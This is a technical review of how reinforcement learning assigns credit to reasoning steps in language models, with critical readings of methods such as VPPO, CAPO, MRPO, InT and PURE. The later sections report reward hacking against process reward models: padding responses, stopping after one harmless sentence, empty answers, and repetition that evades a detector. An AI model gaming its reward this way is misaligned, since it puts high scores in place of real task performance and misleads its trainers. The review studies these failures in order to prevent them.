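In *CAPO*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) look for all the errors in every response, not just the first, even when the answer is right. A general-purpose language model with 70 or 72 billion parameters reads the whole response and lists the wrong steps. It does this four times, and a vote across the four lists decides which steps to penalise. Each token's reward is 2 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus 1 if the token belongs to a wrong step.

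CAPO can therefore distinguish C from D. If the judge assesses each step on its own, C's two rounding errors get a reward of 1 each and its other two steps get 2 each. After normalisation over all tokens in the group, the rounding errors have an advantage of +0.23, about a fifth of the +1.15 for each step of D. With three responses like D and one like C in the group, the mean reward would be 1.875 and the rounding errors would have a negative advantage. In the original group, the correct counts in A and B still get −0.69, so CAPO is better at reducing credit for lucky steps than at giving partial credit when some responses succeed.

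On mathematics benchmarks, CAPO's best variant beat GRPO by 1.7 to 3.6 points across four small models. The largest gain was on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but GRPO was a poor baseline there. The model scored 31.3% before reinforcement learning, 31.2% after GRPO and 34.8% after CAPO.

When Xie and colleagues set the penalty's weight too high, the model wrote long sequences of simple, correct steps and reached fewer right answers. They also observed that rewarding correct steps can slow learning early in training, when those steps often don't lead to a right answer, but is more useful later for telling successful responses apart. Ding and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they penalised flawed positives.

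### Are earlier errors worse?

*Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer open-ended questions about medical images. Responses whose first invalid step came early were more likely to end in a wrong answer, and a larger share of their later steps were also invalid. Jung and colleagues conclude that early mistakes cause later ones. Difficult questions could produce the same pattern, since a model that can't interpret an image will tend to make its first mistake early and make many more after it.

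Their method, MRPO, penalises earlier errors more heavily. A judge model marks a sentence as valid if it agrees with a reference explanation or helps to derive the right answer. When the final answer is wrong, an invalid step k out of K has the advantage

−exp(1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1)) · |Aᵢ|

where Aᵢ is the response's ordinary GRPO advantage. The weight falls from about 2.72 at the first step to 1 at the last. Valid steps get +|Aᵢ|, which has an odd consequence. If a wrong response has an advantage of −2, its valid steps get +2, but if it has an advantage of −0.5, they get only +0.5. The worse a response is relative to its group, the more MRPO reinforces whatever it got right.

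The table shows the four methods applied to a group that contains only A and B, if CAPO's judge accepts B's last sum because the arithmetic is correct and MRPO's judge rejects it because it contradicts the reference. The methods scale advantages differently, so the signs are more informative than the sizes.

| Method | Correct counts in A | Wrong total in A | Correct counts in B | False 7 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
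| VPPO | +0.19 | −0.31 | +0.19 | −0.31 |
| SGPO | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| CAPO | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| MRPO | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1.40 |

MRPO scored 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than GRPO on four models, averaged over eight medical benchmarks, with one training run for each. The GRPO baseline also included the share of valid steps in its reward, so the difference comes from how MRPO distributes credit within a response. Before training, 58.6% of first errors in the responses that Jung and colleagues analysed fell in the first 40% of steps, compared with 21.6% after GRPO and 13.4% after MRPO. These figures came from the same judge as the training rewards, but results from two other judges pointed in the same direction, with a smaller gap between GRPO and MRPO.

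It is less clear that the position of the error is what matters. Jung and colleagues also tried other weights on two of the models.

| Penalty on invalid steps | Weight, first to last step | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (MRPO) | 2.72 to 1 | 26.8 | 29.1 |
| Linear | 1 to 0 | 25.2 | 27.7 |
| Quadratic | 1 to 0 | 25.1 | 27.4 |
| Equal | 1 throughout | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| Ordinary GRPO | – | 26.1 | 28.7 |

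They conclude from the first four rows that weighting by position drives the gains. But the linear and quadratic penalties also fall more heavily on early errors, and both did worse than ordinary GRPO. The exponential penalty is the largest overall, averaging about 1.7. Testing an equal penalty of 1.7 on every invalid step would have shown whether the exponential penalty's advantage comes from its size or from how it varies with position. Early errors also aren't always more damaging than later ones. With the values assumed earlier for response A, its final slip reduced the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.

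Jung and colleagues also tested a CAPO-style penalty. The model's responses shrank to an average of 1.4 steps, presumably because a model that writes fewer steps has fewer chances to make a mistake. But responses grew longer in Xie and colleagues' mathematics experiments. Correct steps may be easier to add in mathematics than in interpreting a medical image.

### When the first error is not the end of the correct work

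VPPO treats everything after the first error as a failure. Suppose a fifth response to the counting problem gives 34 and 20, corrects the first count to 33, finds 6, and then miscalculates the total as 49. Its first error is in step 1, so its correct prefix is empty. The correction and the correct 6 get the same penalty as the original mistake. CAPO would penalise only the 34 and the 49 if its judge assessed the steps accurately.

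SGPO's judge might also treat this response more leniently. Chen and colleagues ask it to identify the first substantive error and explain how that error led to the wrong answer. The repaired 34 did not affect the result, so the judge could place the first error at the final sum. For the same reason, it could pass over a false remark that the rest of the solution never uses. However, the judge now has to determine what caused the failure, which is harder than checking whether a step is valid. The proof that SGPO learns faster than GRPO does not address this difficulty, because it excludes any response in which a correct step follows a wrong one.

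Credit that stops at the first error misses all the correct steps after it, which are common, at least in medical answers. When the first error came in the first fifth of a response, Jung and colleagues' judge still accepted about 35% of the later steps before training and about 57% after MRPO. These steps don't necessarily fix the error, since a sentence can describe one part of an image correctly after another sentence has misread a different part.

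The problem is probably greater for models that reason at length, trying out ideas and abandoning the ones that fail. For example, a solution may assume that a number is even, derive a contradiction and conclude that it is odd. The argument is valid even though the assumption is false, but a PRM that flags the assumption would end the prefix there. Liu and colleagues tested VPPO on models that wrote numbered solutions of at most 4,096 tokens, with the instruction-tuned model's long "thinking" mode switched off, so their results provide little evidence about responses with many false starts.

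Some failed responses contain no error. Chen and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens, and their stronger models used about 6,000 on average, so some responses were cut off during correct reasoning. With the constants assumed above, SGPO would give such a response a reward of about 0.99. VPPO would apply the full penalty to every token in the response, because it grants prefix credit only when the PRM finds an error.

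## Is a correct beginning worth reinforcing when the response failed?

VPPO gives every correct prefix of a wrong response the same credit, whether or not the prefix helps the model solve the problem. But making a prefix more likely raises the model's success rate only if continuing from it succeeds more often than starting from the problem alone. With the values assumed earlier for response A, the three correct counts raise the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.95, so they deserve credit. Another response might begin by correctly counting the 50 even numbers from 1 to 100, which the solution doesn't need.

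Reinforcing correct steps from failed responses may not help on average, because prefixes from failed responses are not a fair sample of the model's prefixes. Suppose a model uses two approaches to a problem equally often and succeeds 80% of the time with the first and 20% with the second. Its overall success rate is 50%, but 80% of its failures began with the second approach. The average chance of success after the opening step of a failed response is therefore only 32%, even if every opening step is valid. Cutting each response just before its first error raises the average, because it leaves out prefixes that already contain a mistake. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

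### More attempts or better starting points?

Before developing VPPO, Liu and colleagues ran a small test of whether the correct prefixes of wrong responses can lead to right answers. A partly trained 4-billion-parameter model wrote 32 responses to each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME. The PRM marked the correct prefix of each wrong response, and the model wrote 32 continuations from each prefix. On eight problems, all 32 original responses had failed but at least one continuation reached the right answer. On one problem, at least one original response had succeeded but none of the continuations did. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model often fails hard problems because it makes a mistake after starting with sound reasoning, not because it lacks the knowledge.

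The prefixes had far more chances, though. Thirty-two wrong responses supply up to 32 prefixes, and so up to 1,024 continuations, compared with 32 attempts at the original problem. The paper has no control with an equal number of fresh attempts, but its other results suggest how much extra attempts matter. When trained with GRPO, the same base model solved 38.3% of AIME problems within 32 attempts and 49.9% within 128, a gain of nearly six points per doubling. At that rate, the five doublings from 32 to 1,024 would add about 29 points, or eight to nine problems out of 30. This estimate is rough because the gains would probably slow down and the percentages average two years of the competition. Still, extra attempts alone could account for most of the eight problems.

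Success rates make a fairer comparison because they don't rise just because a model makes more attempts. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), Qwen3-4B continued failed responses to 2026 AIME problems from ten evenly spaced points, 16 times from each. In the responses shown, it often succeeded from early points, but its success rate dropped sharply at later ones and stayed low. The high early rate may only reflect how often the model solves the problem from scratch. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a test closer to prefix credit, in which new continuations start from the last valid segment before a failure. Some continuations reached the right answer, but for other failures, none did.

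### Correct prefixes of very hard problems

In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) directly compared correct prefixes with fresh attempts. They used 334 olympiad-level problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The model compared a wrong response with a reference solution, identified the first error and wrote a single step to replace it. The table shows the model's results from different starting points. A problem counts as solved if at least one attempt was right.

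| Starting point | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| Correct prefix | 31 | 0.07% |
| Correct prefix and original error | 29 | 0.07% |
| Correct prefix and correction written without the reference | 47 | 0.17% |
| Correct prefix and correction written with the reference | 80 | 1.56% |

Starting from the correct prefix worked no better than starting fresh. It may not have been worse either, because right answers were so rare that chance could explain the difference between 40 and 31 problems solved. The two columns are also inconsistent if each problem got 32 attempts, as the paper reports, because a success rate of 0.10% would then mean about 11 right answers, too few to solve 40 problems. The success rates probably cover more attempts than that.

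Removing the original error made almost no difference to the model's very low chance of success, because the model then had to find a better step itself and rarely did. A correction written using the reference solution raised the success rate about twentyfold. When a 30-billion-parameter model wrote the corrections, the smaller model solved 101 problems.

An earlier experiment in the same paper gave a different result. It used 235 problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 32 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, located the errors and wrote the corrections. The smaller model then solved 98 problems when it started afresh, 120 when it continued from a correct prefix, and 145 when it continued from a prefix with a correction. The success rates were 0.97%, 2.37% and 3.72% respectively, so the correct prefix alone more than doubled the model's chance of success.

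These problems were easier for the model, which solved 42% of them with fresh attempts, compared with 12% in the main experiment. A correct prefix is more useful when the model can finish the solution. Gemini may also have located the errors more accurately, leaving fewer mistakes in the prefixes. In the pilot by Liu and colleagues, the PRM and OpenAI's o1 model identified the same first error in only 60% of about 300 responses. In another 9%, the PRM placed it later than o1 did, so if o1 was right, those "correct" prefixes contained an error.

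### What a correction adds

A correction in InT can repair a mistake and also supply insights needed for the rest of the solution. The model is prompted to sketch the next steps without stating the answer, and to revise the correction if it lacks any key insight. The 80 solved problems therefore reflect the value of these insights as well as of knowing where the error is.

One sample problem is to find the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating pattern. The wrong response included the claim that a finite number of blocks would force the sequence to repeat. The correction mentions the Fibonacci word, a non-repeating sequence of 0s and 1s with exactly k + 1 different blocks of length k. Substituting 2,025 for k gives the answer, 2,026, but the correction passed the model's own check for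 leaked answers because it didn't contain that number.

The same correction also includes the false claim that every block appears exactly once "in a certain pattern". Every block in the Fibonacci word recurs infinitely often. If a continuation reached 2,026 and training then reinforced the correction, this claim would be a lucky step.

Even so, putting the information where the response went wrong seems to help. Yang and colleagues also tested 176 problems that the model had failed to solve in 16 attempts with a hint from the beginning of the reference solution. The model solved 18 of these with corrections, 11 with the hint added to the correct prefix, and 25 with both. The comparison somewhat favours corrections over hints, because the problems were chosen for being hard to solve with hints.

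### Why InT trains on the prefix

InT (Intervention Training) first uses supervised fine-tuning, which makes a given text more likely, and then ordinary reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning text is the correct prefix plus the correction, without the rest of the solution. Yang and colleagues kept a correction only if at least one of 32 continuations reached the right answer, which left 1,076 problems.

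They compared several versions of the fine-tuning on 235 problems. The chosen version solved 202, and the version without the prefix solved 162. The version that added the successful continuation solved 111, which they attribute to the model exploring fewer alternatives. They think the prefix matters because a correction is useful only after the steps it was written for. A model trained on the correction alone may begin differently and make another mistake.

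Training can raise the value of a correct prefix, which is a good reason to reinforce some prefixes that currently rarely lead to success. Suppose that after a correct prefix, a model writes the necessary next step 1% of the time and then succeeds 80% of the time. If every other next step fails, the prefix has a value of 0.8%. If training on a correction raises the probability of the necessary step to 50%, the value rises to 40%.

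Penalising the error would achieve much less. Suppose the model makes the error 60% of the time and training eliminates it, leaving the other options in the same proportions. The probability of the necessary step rises from 1% to 2.5%, and the value of the prefix rises to 2%. VPPO can therefore train the model to avoid the wrong step, but the model still has to find the right one by sampling.

InT's final gains over ordinary reinforcement learning are smaller than the headline figures. The model trained with InT and then reinforcement learning averaged 33.7%, compared with 28.3% for reinforcement learning alone and 21.2% before any training. But these averages include the training problems. On the four test benchmarks alone, the averages are 34.9%, 32.0% and 25.1%, so InT's advantage over reinforcement learning alone falls from 5.5 points to 3.0. The paper also highlights a gain of nearly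 14 points on 40 selected problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, but reinforcement learning alone produced almost 12 of those points.

Fine-tuning on complete reference solutions before reinforcement learning gave a test average of 21.2%, lower than with no training at all. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reference solutions were too unlike the model's own writing. In InT, the model itself writes most of the text, since corrections are typically under 200 tokens and full responses average nearly 7,000. The prefix may therefore help training partly by keeping the text familiar, whether or not its steps make progress.

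### Restarting without rewarding the prefix

A reset method returns to a point in a failed response and samples new continuations from there. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) propose two such methods in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) restarts from a random step, while Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) asks the model to find its own first error and restarts just before it. For each problem, the model writes four responses from the beginning and four continuations from the restart point. Each set forms its own GRPO group, and the shared prefix gets no credit or penalty from the second group.

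Suppose SRPO locates the false 7 in response B and restarts after 33 and 20. If three continuations write 6 and reach 47, while the fourth writes 7 and fails, the new steps get +0.58 in each successful continuation and −1.73 in the failed one. The two correct counts in the prefix get no credit. If all four continuations fail, training wastes some computation, but the model doesn't learn to repeat the prefix.

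A good restart point for training is therefore one from which some continuations succeed and others fail. With four attempts per group and a 50% success rate, all four attempts have the same result in only one group in eight, and the model learns nothing from that group. At a 95% success rate, this happens in about 81% of groups. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses this idea in one of its methods, which starts training attempts from prefixes of wrong responses, chosen to give a success rate near 50%. These prefixes may contain errors, since the aim is to teach the model to recover from them.

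Samanta and colleagues prove that choosing restart points well can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. They call a point improvable if some next step would raise the chance of success by at least a set amount. If one point in ten is improvable, an algorithm that can recognise these points needs about a hundredth of the samples that random restarts need for the same kind of guarantee. However, the algorithm in the proof tries possible next steps uniformly at random, and it needs more samples when there are more possible steps. SRPO samples steps from the model instead, so it may never try the necessary step on problems like those in the main InT experiment.

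SRPO scored highest on seven of ten benchmarks with one model and six with the other, while RRPO did about as well as GRPO. Both models trained on olympiad mathematics, yet the 14-billion-parameter model scored 25.5% on it with SRPO and 25.0% with GRPO, compared with 26.0% before training. On physics questions, it scored 45.5% with SRPO and 26.9% with GRPO, although the SRPO results varied widely between runs. It's hard to see why better credit for mathematical steps would help so much more with physics than with mathematics. The coding results are more convincing. On new test cases for the programming problems used in training, SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO and RRPO two to three times faster.

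In the coding experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 also classified about half of SRPO's restarts as coming at or before the first error, and the rest as keeping the error in the prefix. At least one of four continuations succeeded for 28.7% of restarts in the first group and 16.3% in the second. This fits the idea that a mistake left in the prefix can mislead the model when it continues, an explanation given in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), an earlier paper on the same method of finding errors.

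But an error-free prefix can be very short, or empty if the model restarts at the first step. The comparison therefore shows that removing errors helps, but not that keeping the correct steps does. In fact, Samanta and colleagues report that continuations from the restart points initially succeeded less often than fresh attempts. They attribute this to starting from failed responses, and the errors left in about half of the prefixes probably contributed. The gap narrowed during training as the model got better at correcting its work.

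## What happens when a model is trained to raise its step scores?

VPPO uses a PRM only to find the first error, and reset methods give the correct prefix no reward. A more direct approach is to use the step scores as the reward. Its main advantage is that it needs no known answers. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that many useful tasks have no answer that a program can check. Training on such tasks has to rely on learned scores, which are open to reward hacking.

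### High scores and wrong answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) first measured how editing a solution changes the scores it gets from two 7-billion-parameter PRMs. They had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways, four that leave the reasoning intact and four that alter the question or the logic. One PRM, from the Skywork series, estimates the chance of success, so a response gets the score of its last step. The other, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first error, so a response gets its lowest step score.

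| Change | Average change in score, Qwen | Average change in score, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Making it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Making it shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Inserting an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swapping in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
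| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

They conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning. The table only partly supports this. When the numbers in the question change, the solution reads exactly as well as before, so a scorer that responded only to fluency would not lower its score by 0.85. Some of the smaller drops are also reasonable. In the paper's example of an unfounded assumption, the solution assumes that two numbers are greater than 20 and then continues as before. If the answer stays the same, a PRM that estimates the chance of success should lower its score only slightly.

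The unrelated questions show a clearer failure, since they should make any solution worthless. It is less clear which PRM handles them better. According to the paper's text, Skywork's scores typically fall by about 0.8 and Qwen's barely move, but the averages in the table suggest the opposite.

Training tests a PRM more harshly than editing does because it searches for whatever the PRM scores highly. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With a smaller Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one problem in 30. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had stopped attempting the problems and answered each one with "Alright, let's solve this problem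 step by step."

The Skywork PRM mistakenly gave high scores to elaborate but wrong solutions. The Qwen PRM arguably made no mistakes, because the sentence it scored highest contains no error and a perfect judge of validity would accept it too. Retraining the PRM to reject more invalid steps, as PRISM does, would therefore not solve this problem, which comes from using the lowest step score to measure success when the model can stop writing at any point.

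To find out how much of the gain with the Skywork PRM came from style, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics, then scored them again. The original model's solutions averaged 0.246, while the trained model's averaged 0.641 before rewording and 0.472 after.

total gain = 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395

gain lost through rewording = 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169

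share attributed to style = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

The other 57% survived the rewording, but it may not reflect better reasoning. Accuracy stayed near zero, so the trained model may have been writing content that the PRM wrongly accepts. The 43% is also uncertain, because rewording might lower the score of any solution. Rewording the original model's solutions as well would have shown the size of this effect. It was only 0.02 in the earlier test, but that test used a larger PRM and different solutions.

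These training runs are close to a worst case. A model of this size solves almost no AIME problems, so training had little chance to reinforce real solutions, which also earn high scores. There was also no outcome reward to correct the model. The runs show how far scores and accuracy can diverge, but not how often this happens on problems the model can solve.

### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

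*DeepSeek-R1* listed process reward models (PRMs), which score individual steps, among its unsuccessful attempts in January 2025, as Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Summation*. They argue that reward hacking with PRMs comes mainly from the way reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards. Training computes a step's advantage from its return, which is the sum of all scores from that step to the end of the response. A model can therefore raise the return by including more high-scoring steps, whether or not they help.

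Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to each of the four steps in response D. In response B, it gives 0.9 to each of the two correct counts, −0.8 to the false 7 and 0.2 to the final sum. The totals are 3.6 for D and 1.2 for B. If B opened with ten remarks such as "we need to count the multiples of 3", each scoring 0.9, its total would rise to 10.2, almost three times the total for D, the correct response.

The method that Cheng and colleagues propose, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum:

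return of step t = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

where rₜ is the score of step t, n is the number of steps and w is the position of the worst step. The ten opening remarks would now gain B nothing. Its first step would have a return of −0.8 with or without them, compared with 0.9 for D.

| Step of response B | PRM score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
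| 33 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| 7 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 33 + 20 − 7 = 46 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

In practice, PURE uses a smooth version of this rule. It multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

Low scores get large weights. With T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the false 7 in response B gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

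Using the minimum reduces partial credit, because the two correct counts in B now get the same −0.8 as the mistake. Cheng and colleagues reason that the earlier steps led the model to its worst step and should share the penalty, and they point out that an outcome reward treats failed responses the same way. PURE thus removes the benefit of padding by giving up most of the credit for correct steps in failed responses. It can still rank one failed response above another whose worst step is worse.

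One of their training examples shows how the sum and the smooth minimum differ. A response to a problem about rotating a complex number had three introductory steps followed by six solution steps, several of them wrong. Before any baseline was subtracted, the sum gave the introductory steps +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82. It gave all six solution steps negative values, including one that the PRM had scored 0.90. Training on these values would teach the model to introduce problems without solving them. The smooth minimum, with T = 1 here, gave every step a small negative value, and the largest penalty, −0.32, fell on the first wrong step.

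### Results with the minimum

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a PRM they had built from PRM800K. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks. The last column is for models that also received an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | PRM only | PRM and some outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
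| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

With the sum, training collapsed after 25 steps, and by step 80 the average had fallen to around 30%, well below the model's starting point. With the minimum, the PRM alone worked about as well as outcome rewards and needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. So step scores can be a useful reward on problems the model has a fair chance of solving, even when nobody supplies the answers.

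However, these figures come from each run's best checkpoint and leave out what happened afterwards. Every run that relied only on the PRM ended in reward hacking. In the run that Cheng and colleagues describe in most detail, this happened at step 270, when the PRM's scores rose and accuracy dropped sharply.

The highest average, 53.3%, also depends heavily on one 40-question competition. The model trained on both rewards answered 82.5% of those questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for the models trained on either reward alone. Without that competition, the averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are 46.0% with both rewards, 45.4% with the PRM alone and 45.3% with outcome rewards alone. For the other two models, the advantage of using both rewards does not depend on this competition.

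### Stopping while the score is high

Using the lowest step score as the reward removes the incentive to pad a response. It also creates an incentive to stop early, because another step can lower the reward but never raise it. Models trained only on the PRM ended up writing "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it cannot penalise a response for ending too soon.

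An unsuitable baseline can also distort the number of steps a model writes. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the average step reward of the other responses from each step's reward. If that average is 0.1 and two responses each have a total reward of 0.6, a response with one step ends up with 0.5, while a response with ten steps ends up with −0.4. The model learned to write one extremely long step, the opposite of the splitting that VPPO's first version encouraged, which left the PRM with no separate steps to compare. Computing the baseline per token instead of per step avoided the problem.

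Outcome rewards don't prevent every collapse. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores and kept the outcome rewards. At training step 361, the model began to produce long, highly repetitive responses with correct answers. The program that checks answers accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. Marking repetitive responses as wrong helped little, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

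Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE to compare their unsupervised PRM with one trained on human labels for the same solutions. With the supervised PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to write empty or nearly empty answers within 50 updates, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version did so after several hundred. The supervised PRM scored these answers at about 0.65. With the unsupervised PRM, both models completed all 532 updates without signs of reward hacking. The smaller model averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% after training on outcome rewards.

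The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B did learn to exploit the unsupervised PRM after about 100 updates, by writing one correct step and stopping. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it split the equation into 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3 and wrote nothing more. The PRM gave this a score of 0.99. The step is valid and makes progress, but the model never gave the answer, 7.

To find out why their PRM was more robust, Gadetsky and colleagues used it to label the steps in PRM800K, then trained another PRM on these labels with ordinary supervised training. The policy trained with this second PRM gave no empty answers either, although it now wrote whole solutions as a single step. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the training method. It is still unclear why these labels are better for this purpose, but the reason is probably not accuracy in finding errors, since the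 Qwen PRM that rewarded an empty opening sentence does much better on ProcessBench than the unsupervised PRM.

Their results also cast doubt on outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems as a remedy, since these rewards did not reliably delay hacking. With the supervised PRM, the 1.5-billion-parameter model began hacking earlier when it received them. One likely reason is that an empty answer still earned a high score on the other nine tenths of the problems. Gadetsky and colleagues' PRM-only runs used twice the learning rate that Cheng and colleagues chose, which may explain some of the difference in timing between the two studies.

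### What to do with failed responses

When every problem has a known answer, an outcome reward can make empty answers worthless. Developers must then decide what to do with the step scores of failed responses. Posterior-GRPO gives a process reward only when the result is right. Suppose the process reward is the share of valid steps, added to an outcome reward of 1. Response C would earn 1.5 and D 2, while A and B would earn nothing. This favours sound reasoning among successful responses, but it gives no credit for the correct counts in A and B, and the model learns nothing when every response fails.

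*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses step scores only to choose which responses to train on. Its method, PROF, generates more responses than it needs, separates the right ones from the wrong ones and keeps roughly equal numbers of each where possible. Among right responses, it keeps those with the highest average step scores, so with a good PRM it would keep D and drop C. PROF then trains the model on the remaining responses using ordinary GRPO with outcome rewards.

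PROF has two versions, which differ in how they treat wrong responses. PROF-POS chooses among them at random. PROF-BOTH is meant to drop those with high step scores, because a wrong answer after sound steps gives a mixed training signal. The paper's pseudocode, read literally, would keep them instead. As described, PROF-BOTH would tend to drop response A, so its three correct counts would be neither penalized nor rewarded. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that penalties on near misses do the most harm, but it also discards the kind of response that Di and colleagues found most useful for training.

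The table compares both versions with GRPO and with a blended reward like the mixture of step scores and outcome reward that did worse than GRPO in the VPPO experiments. Its figures are averages over five benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Blended reward | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

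The blended reward again did worse than GRPO on every model. Responses became longer and more repetitive, which raised their average step score. PROF-POS, which ignores the step scores of wrong responses, is the only method in the table that beat GRPO on all three models. In further tests, filtering only the wrong responses by step score helped less than filtering only the correct ones. Most of PROF's benefit therefore seems to come from selecting better correct responses.

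The filter is only moderately good at finding flawed reasoning. Among 2,000 responses from the 7-billion-parameter model before training, a Claude model judged that 26% of those with correct answers contained a flaw. Dropping the lowest-scoring half of the correct responses removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from dropping half at random, and lowered the share of flawed responses from 26% to about 18%. On test problems, Claude found flaws in 6% of correct responses after training with PROF and 8% after training with ordinary GRPO. Both figures are much lower than 26%, so outcome rewards may account for most of the improvement, though the problems differed before and after training.

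In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) change what the PRM predicts. Their method, conditional reward modelling, estimates hₜ, the probability that a response goes irrecoverably wrong at step t if it hasn't already done so. The predicted chance of success and the reward for a step are

S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

rₜ = log(1 − hₜ)

The rewards add up to log S, which ties them to the outcome. No reward is positive, so adding easy steps cannot raise a response's total reward. Suppose the model estimates h as 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.90 for the four steps of response A. The rewards are then −0.02, −0.02, −0.05 and −2.30, with by far the largest penalty on the wrong total, and the predicted chance of success is 9%.

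Much of this precision disappears when training credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. The first correct count then has a return of −2.39, slightly worse than the mistake's −2.30. Subtracting the same baseline from both still leaves the correct count with the lower value. PPO has the same weakness at λ = 1.

Zhang and colleagues justify their reward with a theorem about reward shaping. Under this theorem, adding the change in some function of the state to the true reward does not change which policy is best. But when they train without known answers, there is no true reward to add this change to. The model is learning only to raise a predicted chance of success, so the theorem does not protect against hacking. An empty answer could earn close to the maximum reward unless the scorer had learned to treat stopping early as a failure.

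The experimental results are still strong. When trained without known answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.5% over six benchmarks with conditional rewards, 42.2% with PURE and 36.9% with an ordinary PRM. Outcome rewards alone gave 43.7%. With the ordinary PRM, but not with conditional rewards, the reward rose quickly while responses became long and repetitive and accuracy fell. Conditional rewards lead outcome rewards partly because the model solved four more problems on the 2024 AIME, but the lead is still about three points without that competition.

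Another option is to leave the failed responses unchanged and compare them with a correct one. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) do this in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, where half of the questions cannot be answered from the information given. In one dataset, the model must work out the price of a dish from a chain of statements about other prices. After GRPO with outcome rewards, all three models tested answered "Unknown" to every question and scored 50%. All responses to the same question then get the same reward, so the model can't improve.

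The ANCHOR method solves the problem of groups in which every response fails by adding a complete reference solution to each group as a successful response. Accuracy rose to 60.6%, 65.7% and 99.3% on the three models. However, the method requires full solutions and still gives no separate credit to correct steps in failed responses.

### How much weight should the steps get?

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tried different mixtures of process and outcome rewards on grade-school problems, using a model with only half a billion parameters. They did not need a PRM because a program compared each step with the calculations in a reference solution. The process reward was the share of steps that matched. They penalized responses more than one and a half times as long as the reference solution.

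| Process weight | Outcome weight | Accuracy | Responses with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% | – |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% | – |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% | 22% |

Process rewards alone gave the highest accuracy but the least valid reasoning, although according to the paper's abstract they lead to more valid steps. The model's responses averaged over six steps more than the reference solutions, which left more room for contradictions. Validity was measured on only 45 questions, so the 22% of responses that were valid amount to ten. That share rose to 60% with an outcome weight of 0.1, an increase that is hard to explain and may be partly due to variation between training runs.

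The gain in accuracy is more convincing because it comes from 1,319 test problems. But it doesn't show that credit for intermediate steps is better than credit for the answer. The last calculation in a reference solution usually produces the answer, so the process reward also gave credit for right answers.

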